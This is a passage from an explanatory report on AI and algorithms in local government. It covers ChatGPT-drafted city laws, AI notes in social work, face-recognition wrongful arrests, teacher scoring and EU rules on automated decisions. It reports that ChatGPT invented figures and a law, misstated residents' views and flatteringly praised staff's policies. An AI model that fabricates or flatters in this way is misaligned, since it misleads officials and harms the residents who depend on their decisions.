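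Spell also had ChatGPT write a policy under Title VI, the federal law against discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his one-sentence prompt, apart from a note explaining the term, as "write a Title VI policy for the City of Kingsland". The city passed the policy four days later, with only the contact details changed.

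#### The city manager's account of his review

Spell told Hsieh that a person reviews every ordinance, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text unedited if it meets his needs. The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) contrasts this with ChatGPT sessions that lasted as little as three minutes before the text went onto the council's agenda. A short session doesn't prove that nobody read the text, because Spell could have read it carefully afterwards. But any review missed the heavy industrial zone and the annual fee, mistakes that people with local knowledge could recognise.

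The council's vote was a second chance to find them. Spell did not tell members before they voted that ChatGPT had written the text, and Kingsland had no policy on using AI. A member who assumed that a lawyer had adapted the ordinance to Kingsland's code would have had less reason to check it against the code. In Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, commissioners knew enough to argue about the use of AI, and one said that it had drafted agenda items in whole or in part, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026).

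These documents are general rules, not decisions about individuals. They affect individuals through enforcement, such as when a clerk charges someone a fee or an official refuses a landowner a permit. The clerk or official may decide the case without a model and still apply a rule that a model drafted. A mistake in the rule affects everyone it covers, as a mistake in the Dutch student-grants software did.

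### Chat logs from Bellingham and Everett

Bellingham and Everett, two cities in Washington State, used ChatGPT for a wider range of documents. They responded fastest and most fully when the broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS asked nearly a dozen cities in the state for two years of chat logs. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes most of the logs as mundane, such as requests to format a spreadsheet or soften the tone of an email.

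Some of the text went to people outside city government. When an older man in Bellingham emailed that he couldn't afford his utilities, an official pasted his email into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response". Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, signed a letter supporting a grant application by the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe. About half of the letter's sentences matched ChatGPT's output fully or in part. Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, sent a member of Congress a letter about police drones. ChatGPT had written the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt, and Franklin could not remember whether her staff had told her so.

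None of the documents Sanford reviewed disclosed the use of AI, although state guidance calls for labels. Everett's July 2024 guidance also called for staff to label AI-generated material released to the public for policy decisions, but they did not do so consistently. Lund thought labels would eventually be unnecessary because AI was becoming so common. A label would show that a model had contributed to a document, but not whether it had corrected the grammar or supplied the argument.

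Both mayors said that staff review everything ChatGPT generates. In the logs, employees noticed invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport, a state law that does not exist and wrong percentages in an analysis of housing costs by race. Everett's council later approved a development plan with long passages from ChatGPT, and Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published version. Many people had worked on that plan, whereas a reply to one resident may have only one reader before it goes out.

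The logs can't show how often review fails. An employee who notices an error may complain to the chatbot, which leaves a record, but one who misses it copies the text without comment. The logs are also incomplete. ChatGPT had not saved Lund's conversations because she had used it without logging in.

One of the errors misrepresented residents' opinions. Everett asked residents to comment on its draft plan, and ChatGPT summarised 29 of their comments as showing significant concern about rapid development. With only 29 to read, the employee was able to check the summary and found the comments mostly supportive of more housing. If there had been 2,900, an employee without time to read them might have told the council that residents opposed growth.

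Asking the same chatbot for a second opinion would be a poor substitute for reading the source. ChatGPT often praised reports and policies when staff asked for feedback. It called a proposed zoning policy for a low-income neighbourhood "thoughtfully designed". OpenAI has since released other models, starting with a noticeably less flattering one in August 2025, so the frequency of such errors in these logs does not reliably indicate how often current models make them.

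### Notes and summaries in British social work

In social work, a generated document can directly affect a decision about one person. A social worker visits someone who needs care and records the conversation, and a tool turns the recording into a transcript, a summary or a draft assessment. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) reports that British councils use commercial tools for this, such as Magic Notes, as well as Minute, which the government developed. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body where Parker works, found such tools in use in 85 local authorities.

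The institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers who had used the tools, along with senior staff who bought or evaluated them. The research took place in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. Social workers described "gibberish" in the output and false statements in people's care records, including some incorrect warnings that a person had thought about suicide. Interviews can show that such errors occur, but not what share of records contain them.

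A false warning of this kind could lead to an unnecessary intervention, and it could remain on file. The next social worker to read the file was not at the visit and cannot check the warning against memory. If that worker asks a model to summarise the file, the warning may appear again, now apparently supported by an official record.

*Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the social workers differed widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them. Some councils limit the tools in high-stakes legal processes, while others use them more broadly. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* adds that transcription may work less well for people whose accents or speech patterns are under-represented in the tools' data. A tool with an acceptable average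 error rate could therefore make many more errors for some residents.

#### The same care record with the gender changed

Even an accurate summary can make one person seem to need less help than another. Rickman (2025) tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, a London School of Economics study that used the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman made a second version of each record with the person's gender changed, then had four models summarise both versions, which produced 29,616 pairs of summaries. The two records in each pair differed only in gender, so a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from gender.

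Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024. The other two, BART and T5, dated from 2019 and served as a benchmark. Gemma's summaries differed most by gender. They emphasized men's physical and mental health problems more and described those problems more directly, while playing down women's needs. In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, but described the woman as independent despite her limitations. Llama 3's summaries showed no gender differences on any measure.

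A council's choice of model could therefore affect how serious a woman's needs appear. The study compared only summaries, so it does not show that any woman received less care. A social worker who knows the woman might ignore the wording, but a manager who approves care packages from summaries alone would find that harder, and would see nothing wrong in the woman's summary without comparing it to the man's.

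Larger models do not necessarily write less biased summaries. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined open-source models' summaries of interviews in which people described their lives. The models tended to emphasise work for Black women and leisure for white women, and often gave too little weight to emotionally important events. Some larger models may have introduced more bias when they had to interpret an interview in their own words. The study used research interviews rather than case files, but a social worker's visit also produces a long personal account that a model must shorten.

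### What a proper review would require

To review a generated note, a social worker needs the recording or full transcript of the visit. She can check each statement in the note by searching for the passage it came from, which would expose an invented remark about suicide in a minute or two. To find something the person said that the note leaves out, she has to remember the visit or go through the whole record, because she has no statement in the note to search for.

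Checking a generated note against the transcript takes time. Suppose a social worker's 50-minute visit produces a 7,000-word transcript, and writing the note by hand would take her 45 minutes. Reading a generated note takes five minutes, so she saves 40 if she signs it straight away. If she also reads the transcript at 250 words a minute, she spends another 28 minutes and saves only 12. If the council counts on the full 40 minutes when it sets her caseload, she has no time for the check, and automation bias would be partly a result of her schedule.

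She can check the note faster if she reads it soon after the visit, while her memory is fresh. She may remember information the model missed, much as hearing the call helped Allegheny's screeners. Her memory will help less if she approves a week's notes on Friday afternoon. She could also write down her main conclusions before opening the draft, as the caseworkers in Fribourg did before they saw a prediction.

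A city also needs a log that keeps the prompt, the first draft and the signed version. The *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* require city staff to record their use of generative AI, but a list of uses would not show what staff changed. The AI Governance Institute recommends that a reviewer record at least one edit, comment or sign-off before anyone approves a generated document. An employee could meet this standard with a trivial edit, such as moving a comma. An unchanged draft doesn't prove carelessness either, since it may have been correct.

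A council could learn more by having a second social worker compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings and count false statements and missing facts. It should do the same for notes that staff wrote themselves, because people also mishear and forget. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the tools have made records worse.

### Whether the saved time reaches residents

The main argument for drafting tools is that paperwork keeps staff away from the people they are supposed to help. Almost all the social workers in the institute's study reported meaningful benefits (Government Technology, *AI transcription in social work saving time*), including less administration, better relationships with the people they supported and a better balance between work and home (Information for Practice, *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*, 2026). A worker who doesn't have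 to take notes can also look at the person who is talking. Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people in care, but that failing to review the outputs properly could have serious consequences.

City officials give similar reasons for using AI. Spell told Transformer that ChatGPT took over grunt work and gave him time to visit construction projects. Franklin pointed to Washington's 1% cap on increases in property tax revenue, and said that Everett's communications team had turned to AI after losing staff. If the city would otherwise not reply, a resident may be better off with a generated reply.

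These accounts make it plausible that the tool saves time, but interviews can't measure how much or show who benefits. A council could use the saved hours for longer visits or give each social worker more cases. The institute found that councils' own evaluations focus on efficiency rather than on the people who receive care. A council could learn more by introducing the tool in randomly chosen teams first and comparing them with the other teams on how long social workers spend with each person, how many errors enter the records and what care people receive.

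## Who answers for a wrong decision and how a resident can contest it

British social workers remain responsible for a care record that a tool has drafted, even though a company built the tool and a council bought it. If a false statement in the record leads to a wrong decision, the person it harms needs to know who must explain the mistake and who can correct it.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines *accountability* as a relation in which someone must explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. In Bovens's terms, the *actor* is the person or body that must explain the decision, and the *forum* is the one that judges it. A forum can be a court, an auditor, an ombudsman or a city council. Suppose a traffic warden tickets a van that is unloading goods, and the driver objects. The warden has to say what she saw, and an appeals officer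 can question her and cancel the ticket. If she makes many such mistakes, her manager can retrain or dismiss her.

A city can be held to account in some ways but not in others. In Gothenburg, auditors severely criticised the school board for its placements but recommended discharging it from liability, and no court examined the algorithm.

If a decision is automated, no official has judged the individual case, so nobody can describe how they weighed it. Somebody at the agency should still be able to explain the rule, the data and the tests the system passed before the city relied on it. Automation can also help those who review the city's decisions. Goldsmith and Yang note that audits work best on standardised decisions and become harder when officials use more discretion. If the city lets an auditor see an automated rule, any mistake the auditor finds in it is relevant to every case the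 rule covers.

A human-in-the-loop decision has a named official, who can explain how she used the model's score but often not how the model produced it. She probably did not choose the model, the threshold or the size of her caseload.

### Many hands and one signature

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any one of them. Using a model involves even more people, such as the supplier's engineers and the manager who sets the threshold. After New York issued wrong bus-lane tickets, for example, the supplier blamed a configuration issue, and the transportation department would not explain why its reviewers had approved hundreds of them.

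Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign accountability. It can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or every member equally, or each person for their own contribution. The last option seems the fairest, but the forum has to find out what each person did. A driver with a wrong ticket can't do that, so holding the whole organisation to account is the most useful option for her.

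Blame for a wrong decision often falls on the last person who handled the case. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article that draws on accidents in aviation and nuclear power. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

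In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns that an official may stay responsible on paper while relying too heavily on a machine in practice. A caseworker who approves a wrong score could be in this position. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on tools that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. If this also happens in city offices, a city could give its staff a tool that makes them less vigilant and then discipline them for missing a mistake.

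Blaming an official is fair if she ignored a clear warning and had the time, information and authority to reach a different decision.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. Machines that learn can behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators could have predicted, so he concluded that nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

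Few city systems fit this description. Homebase's questionnaire assigns fixed points, and Rotterdam's model stopped learning once its builders had trained it. Staff could not have predicted every score, but they could have tested how often the scores were wrong and for whom. Rotterdam had written code for some of these tests but did not use it.

A broader reply is that an agency remains answerable whatever tool it uses. Matthias asks whether a person deserves blame, but a city can owe a resident an explanation, a correction or compensation even if no employee deserves blame. A city that sends out a wrong bill has to correct it, whether a clerk, a printer or a learning algorithm caused the error.

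This reply settles who should answer, but a resident may still be unable to make the city answer. An *accountability gap* is a harm from an official decision that nobody has to explain, correct or pay for. It can arise for ordinary reasons, such as a secret formula, missing records or the cost of a lawyer.

### Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit

On 9 January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a theft he had not committed. They arrested him in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, from the civil-liberties group ACLU, calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face-recognition match. The ACLU represented him in a lawsuit against the city, its police chief and a detective.

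Face-recognition software turns a picture of a face into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of stored photographs. It usually returns a list of the most similar faces, with a score for each. The list will contain somebody even if the person in the picture is not in the database.

The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which presents Williams's side, gives the fullest account of what happened. In its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2023), the city admitted some of the allegations and denied others.

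The thief took five watches in October 2018. Five months later, an investigator sent the Michigan State Police a still from the shop's video for a face search. According to the complaint, the still was dark and blurred, and the man in it wore a baseball cap and faced away from the camera. The state police sent back one name, Williams's, based on the photo on his expired driving licence. The state also had a newer photograph of him, which the search had not matched.

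The city admits that the state police's report carried a prominent warning that it was only a lead and not *probable cause*, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest. It also admits that its own officers did not ask for the software's confidence score or the other possible matches.

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. He tried and failed to show a photo line-up to people who had been in the shop, then showed it to a theft-prevention contractor for the shop instead. According to the complaint, she had seen only the video, knew there had been a face match, and compared the six photographs with a still she had brought. She picked Williams. Bussa wrote a request for an arrest warrant the same day, and the complaint alleges that it left all of this out. The city disputes this account of the line-up and the request.

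The table shows what each person relied on, according to the complaint.

| Who | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State police | Named Williams as a lead | A still from the shop's video |
| Detective | Put Williams in a line-up | The lead |
| Contractor | Picked Williams | The same video, and knowing that there was a match |
| Supervisor | Approved the warrant request | The detective's request |
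| Prosecutor | Authorised the request | The detective's request, without the video |
| Magistrate | Issued the warrant | The detective's request, without the video |
| Arresting officers | Arrested Williams | The warrant |

All of these decisions rested on one poor picture. Nobody asked Williams where he had been, although he says he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time. The supervisor worked mainly in timekeeping and had no experience with investigations. He, the prosecutor and the magistrate may have trusted a colleague's account, as they would in any other case, rather than deferring to the software, and may not have known how much of that account came from it.

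James Craig, the police chief at the time, later called Bussa's work "clearly sloppy". Bussa had a printed warning in front of him, so he was more than a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. But the complaint alleges that the department had no policy on face recognition at the time of the search and had not trained him as a detective. Blaming only Bussa would have left those problems in place for the next detective.

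#### Why the line-up added so little

A line-up is useful evidence if the witness is much more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds of guilt after the pick = odds before × P(picked | guilty) / P(picked | innocent)

Suppose one suspect in five is guilty, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If police suspect people for reasons unrelated to their looks, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time. A pick is then eight times as likely for a guilty suspect as for an innocent one, so it raises the odds of guilt from 1:4 to 2:1, and the probability from 20% to 67%.

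A face search, however, finds people because they look like the culprit, so the witness might pick an innocent suspect 60% of the time. A pick would then multiply the odds of guilt by only 1.33, to 1:3, and raise the probability of guilt from 20% to 25%. These numbers are invented, but a witness is likely to repeat the software's mistake because both judge resemblance. In a brief for a later Detroit case, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive.

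#### What the settlement changed

Williams sued in April 2021 and settled in June 2024. Detroit paid him $300,000, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The city did not admit liability under the settlement terms, which are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

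Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on the basis of a face match and a photo line-up alone. They also need independent evidence, and must have some of it before they hold the line-up. The witness must have seen the crime, must not know about the face search and must see the photographs one at a time. The officer showing them must not know which one is the suspect's, and the photograph that the search found must not be included.

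Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match. This may catch careless comparisons, but all three look at the same pictures, so the rule on independent evidence probably protects people more. The report on a match must also list any flaws in the picture and how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. The prosecutor receives this report in every case that leads to charges. In Williams's case, a reader could have asked why his newer licence photograph had not matched.

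The court can enforce the agreement for four years, and the city cannot weaken the new rules during that time. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that Williams was mostly happy with the result, although he had wanted the police to stop using the technology altogether.

Detroit police ran 28 face searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, a 91% drop from 2023, according to BridgeDetroit. The department attributes the decline to stricter rules. Only one of the nine searches produced a lead, while 60% of the 115 requests in 2020 led to a possible match. The department has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or a conviction, so outsiders can't tell how many arrests followed searches under the old rules or how many of those arrests were wrong.

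#### Two lawsuits against detectives

Detroit's police adopted a rule in 2019 that a face recognition match could never be the sole basis for an arrest. The rule did not protect Porcha Woodruff. Police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after a face search led them to put an old photograph of her in a line-up and the victim picked her. A federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit against the officer in August 2025. According to Michigan Public (2025), the judge ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

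In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio go ahead. Osorio says a detective in Florence relied only on a face match to identify him as a cheque fraudster. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from many personal lawsuits. The court has not yet decided whether Osorio's allegations are true.

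The rulings come from different courts and concern different facts, but together they suggest that a line-up held after a face search may protect the officer in court even when it adds almost no evidence of guilt. The wrongly arrested person can then hold only the department to account, and the department may reply that its officer acted lawfully.

### Teachers in Houston who could not check their scores

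Williams could show that he was not the man in the video, but teachers in Houston had no comparable way to prove that their evaluation scores were wrong. The Houston Independent School District, which is separate from the city government, bought a system called EVAAS from the software company SAS. EVAAS estimated how much a teacher's pupils had progressed on standardised tests compared with other pupils, and the district used low scores as grounds for dismissing teachers.

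SAS treated its software as a trade secret. The district did not have the full formula and did not check the scores or hire anyone to check them. Several teachers and their union sued in 2014. Their expert had more access to the code than any teacher could get, but he could not reproduce the scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The constitution's guarantee of due process requires a public employer to give teachers a fair chance to respond before it takes away a job they have a right to keep. The judge reasoned that teachers don't have that chance if they can't check their scores, which could be wrong because of a typing error or a fault in the code. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers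 on the basis of scores they could not verify.

An administrator in Houston could say that a teacher had a low score but not how the score was produced. SAS, the supplier, could have explained it, but SAS answered to the district under a contract and owed the teachers no explanation. The ruling suggested that a public body can let a supplier keep its formula secret as long as it does not use the results to dismiss people.

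The case also showed why an agency may resist correcting even an obvious mistake. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score separately. Each score depended on everyone else's, as with Gothenburg's school places, so the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could have changed every other score.

Bunnell, in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms*, argues that in the United States, weak public-records laws and courts' protection of trade secrets keep many errors hidden. Agencies often respond to requests for code slowly, partially or not at all. In Sweden, a court rejected Trelleborg's trade-secret claim.

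### What a resident can do in each arrangement

A resident who wants to contest a decision needs to find out that a model was involved, get reasons and be heard. If the decision was wrong, someone must then change it and look for other people with the same problem. The table compares how far automated and human-in-the-loop decisions allow these steps.

| | Automated decision | Human-in-the-loop decision |
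|---|---|---|
| Learn that a model was used | Neighbours with the same odd result may notice a pattern | The official's signature can hide the model |
| Get reasons | The rule and data explain the result completely, if the city discloses them | The official can give her own reasons but may not know the model's |
| Be heard | Usually only after the decision | Possibly before it, if the official meets the resident |
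| Have the outcome changed | Someone must correct the data or the rule, or make an exception | The official can change it herself, if the rules allow |
| Have other cases reopened | The city can run a corrected rule on all past cases | Staff must re-examine the cases one by one |

To contest a decision, residents first have to find out that a tool played a part in it. Many never do, such as the families whom New York's child-protection agency ranks for extra review. Residents can learn from a public register that a city has a tool, but not whether the tool affected their own case. New Jersey requires the authorities to tell defendants if police used face recognition in the investigation.

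Mireia Yurrita and colleagues at Delft University of Technology interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to tourists about a system for detecting illegal holiday lets. Twenty of them judged the decision-maker's integrity by what the decision was based on. They wanted to know which rule they had broken. One argued that a small flat and a neighbour's complaint proved nothing. Even an accurate list of the factors that raised a person's score would not satisfy such a resident.

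Michigan used an algorithm to cut off food assistance for anyone with an outstanding arrest warrant for a serious crime. According to Bunnell, it wrongly disqualified more than 19,000 people without sufficient notice or a chance to respond. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that the state had to provide both before stopping benefits. Involving officials does not guarantee a chance to respond either. At least six people dealt with Williams's case before his arrest, and none spoke to him.

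The best figures on appeals come from the Dutch scan cars. Drivers contest about one fine in six and win about 60% of the time, so the officers who approve the fines miss many errors that a driver can prove. Drivers who object probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 60% rate can't be applied to all fines. There are no comparable figures on how often people successfully contest similar decisions that an official made using a score.

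Many people have good reason not to object. A driver with a 60% chance of cancelling an €80 fine would save €48 on average by objecting, which may not be worth an afternoon spent collecting evidence. Individual appeals therefore work worst for small mistakes that affect many people, and automated systems are especially likely to make such mistakes.

A resident may succeed in contesting a wrong decision only after it has done serious harm. After an alleged face match, a Tennessee woman spent six months in detention for North Dakota bank thefts she had not committed. She is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a man whose wrongful arrest in Jacksonville cost him $45,000 and led to a court order separating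 him from his daughter. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report that should have been erased remained.

**Other people's cases.** Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 mistakes, and Bunnell reports that they led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. A state that has kept the data can correct such decisions in bulk, as the MTA did with New York's bus-lane tickets.

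Under the settlement, Detroit police had to review every arrest and warrant that followed a facial recognition match between February 2017 and August 2023, and check whether there had been a line-up and whether any independent evidence existed. They could do this only because the department had kept a log of its searches. If they found no independent evidence, they had to tell the prosecutor, who might then inform the defence (ACLU, 2024). The agreement does not require the police to tell the arrested person directly. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit, but it could not immediately supply a summary of the findings.

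An earlier review might have prevented Williams's arrest. More than three months before the arrest, the department had banned face searches for non-violent thefts. According to the complaint, the department did not apply the new rules to cases where it had already run a search, so the warrant for Williams stayed active.

### Feeling fairly treated and being correctly treated

Residents may also care who makes a decision, not only whether it is right. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment with 223 people. Each participant read about a city that wanted to find illegal holiday lets, a scenario based on a system Amsterdam had proposed. In one version, an AI system assessed a reported address, and the owner automatically received a warning letter if it found a problem. In the other, a civil servant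 looked at the system's output and used their own judgment to decide whether to send the letter.

The researchers also varied whether the system applied rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity on scales from −3 to 3, then rated the fairness of the whole process.

Participants rated the civil servant with AI higher than the AI alone on ability, integrity and benevolence. The average benevolence score was −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, so even the civil servant with AI seemed somewhat unkind to them. Fairness ratings were an estimated 1.25 points higher with the civil servant. Higher ratings for ability and integrity could explain this difference, but benevolence did not independently predict fairness. However, participants gave all these ratings in one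 sitting, and some may have rated the decision-maker's integrity higher because they found the process fair.

Using rules instead of probabilities made no clear difference to how people rated the decision-maker's integrity, contrary to what the interviewees had said. People who agreed with the city's policy on holiday lets gave slightly higher ratings. A survey of residents about a model could therefore partly measure their opinion of the policy.

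Two earlier studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness between decisions made by AI alone and those made by AI with a person. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that their result may have differed because the civil servant in the Delft experiment made the decision, whereas the person in the earlier studies only supervised the system. If they are right, having an official supervise a system may not reassure people. The Delft participants, however, were judging a story about somebody else's warning letter, and a person who has just lost a benefit may react differently.

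The experiment also did not measure whether the decisions were correct. Participants learned that a civil servant would use their own judgment, and they had no reason to doubt it. A resident who receives a real letter signed by an official can't tell whether the official studied the file for an hour or approved it in seconds, so the decision could seem equally fair either way.

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 50 of its 1,000 applicants. It then introduces a short meeting in which an official listens carefully to each of them but always confirms the result. More applicants may feel fairly treated, but the same 50 still go without the benefit. Another office with the same problem finds the faulty rule and pays all 50 without speaking to any of them. They get what the law entitles them to, though some may still resent how the office treated them.

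Being heard matters even if it does not change the result, because it shows respect. It can also make decisions more accurate if residents supply facts missing from the file and the official is free to act on them. A city should therefore measure both respect and accuracy, by asking residents how it treated them and by having someone re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those nobody contested. The number of appeals is a poor substitute for either measure, because people who feel an official has listened to them may be less likely to appeal, even when the decision is wrong.

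## Where the law separates automated from assisted decisions

In Europe, an official's signature on a decision can reduce a resident's legal rights, even though it may make the decision seem fairer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people extra protection when a decision about them is made without a person. Suppose two cities use the same model to decide who gets help with the rent. In the first, software sends out refusals automatically. In the second, an official approves 200 refusals an hour without opening the files. If a court accepts that the official made those decisions, the second city's residents lose the extra protection, although the model determined the result in both cities.

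European regulators ask whether the human step in a decision is meaningful. *Meaningful human intervention* is review by a person with the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome. The regulators warn in joint guidelines, quoted in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that an organisation can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement".

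### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted this article in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The CJEU held that Article 22 is a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

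The ban does not apply if a contract makes the automated decision necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. Cities usually need such a law, because someone who depends on a benefit can hardly consent freely. The protection must at least let the person give their view, challenge the decision and have a human intervene. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

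The case began when a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU disagreed, holding that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, which SCHUFA did automatically. The score also affected the woman significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

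The court also wanted to ensure that the woman could get an explanation of her score. If the bank alone had counted as the decision-maker, she could have asked it to explain, but it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would not have had to tell her. Houston's teachers faced the same problem with their school district and its software supplier.

Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it but not when another does. He sees this as a practical difficulty for the agency that produces the score, because it has to inform people before it processes their data and may not know then how its clients will use the score.

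### Applying the judgment to a city's flag

A city often both produces and uses a score, so a resident can ask the same body about both. This weakens the argument about a gap between two organisations, but the court's reading of "decision" in SCHUFA still applies. Two weeks after that judgment, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), applied this reading to a public employment service that used a model to estimate people's chances of finding work. The Austrian court held that profiling is itself an automated decision if it largely determines what someone then does about the person. It repeated this test in June 2026.

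Staff in the hypothetical benefits office described earlier investigate 70 of the 100 files that the model flags. That is well short of "almost all cases", so a court might decide that the flag is not a decision. But the percentage alone is weak evidence. Suppose two other offices each investigate 98 of 100 flagged files.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged files investigated if staff see the flags | 98 | 98 |
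| The same files investigated if the flags are hidden | 20 | 98 |

Office A's staff rely heavily on the flags. Office B's staff would investigate the same number of files without them, perhaps because the fraud is obvious. A judge who knew only the 98% figure would treat the two offices alike. The CJEU did not face this problem, because it accepted the German court's finding that the banks relied on the score.

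A low rate of agreement with the model can mislead too. Suppose a third office has 100 flagged files but time for only 70 investigations, so its staff drop 30 at random and investigate the rest without looking at why the model flagged them. The office departs from the model in 30% of flagged cases, yet no official has judged whether any of the 70 people should be investigated.

A court would therefore need evidence of what staff do without the flag, such as a trial that hides it in some cases or a comparison of people just above and below the threshold. It would also need to know how long staff spend on a file, what they can see besides the flag, and what happens to those who override it. Few residents could collect such evidence. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully, so the city should have to provide it. In Gothenburg, by contrast,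 the court made Kronblad prove that software had chosen the school places.

Public bodies don't always have evidence of meaningful human intervention. In August 2025 the Dutch data protection authority asked the national tax administration for a plan to bring its risk selection into line with the law (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). One of its four requirements was that selection must not have significant consequences for people until an official has intervened meaningfully. The authority was concerned that this did not always happen, or that the tax administration could not show that it did.

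### When being selected counts as a decision

A flag may lead only to a check, and Article 22 applies only if the effect on the person is significant. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) discusses when an effect counts as significant. The authority wrote it for the tax administration, but much of it concerns government in general.

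Having to send in more information is not normally a significant effect, even if it takes some time, and neither is a higher chance that an official will discover a mistake. An unannounced home visit is different if it happens only because a computer selected the person. Effects can also become significant if the city shares the flag with other agencies, or if one flag leads to checks year after year.

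By this standard, a request for bank statements prompted by Rotterdam's fraud model would probably not be a significant effect, but a home visit in which investigators count toothbrushes probably would be. The authority adds that if the computer in effect decides who gets a home visit, and the official doesn't know exactly how the selection works, the visit results from an automated decision, which is illegal unless a specific law allows it.

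The official must therefore understand the selection rule. She can learn how a model selects cases in general without seeing the score of the family she is visiting, so an agency can still hide scores from staff. New York's child-protection agency does this to keep scores from influencing an investigation.

Dutch law generally lets public bodies automate decisions that do not rely on *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Whether a rule counts as profiling depends on its purpose. A tax office that picks out everyone who claims more than a certain amount is only applying the law if it does so because a different rate applies to them, but it is profiling them if it does so because people who claim that much often make mistakes. A model that labels 1% of applicants as high risk has also profiled the other 99%, because it has labelled them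 as low risk.

The authority allows automated risk selection without a special law if five conditions are met. The agency must check for discrimination beforehand and periodically afterwards. An official must intervene meaningfully before the selection has consequences, and the selection must not automatically have other significant effects. The person must be able to find out about the selection, normally by the time they receive the final decision.

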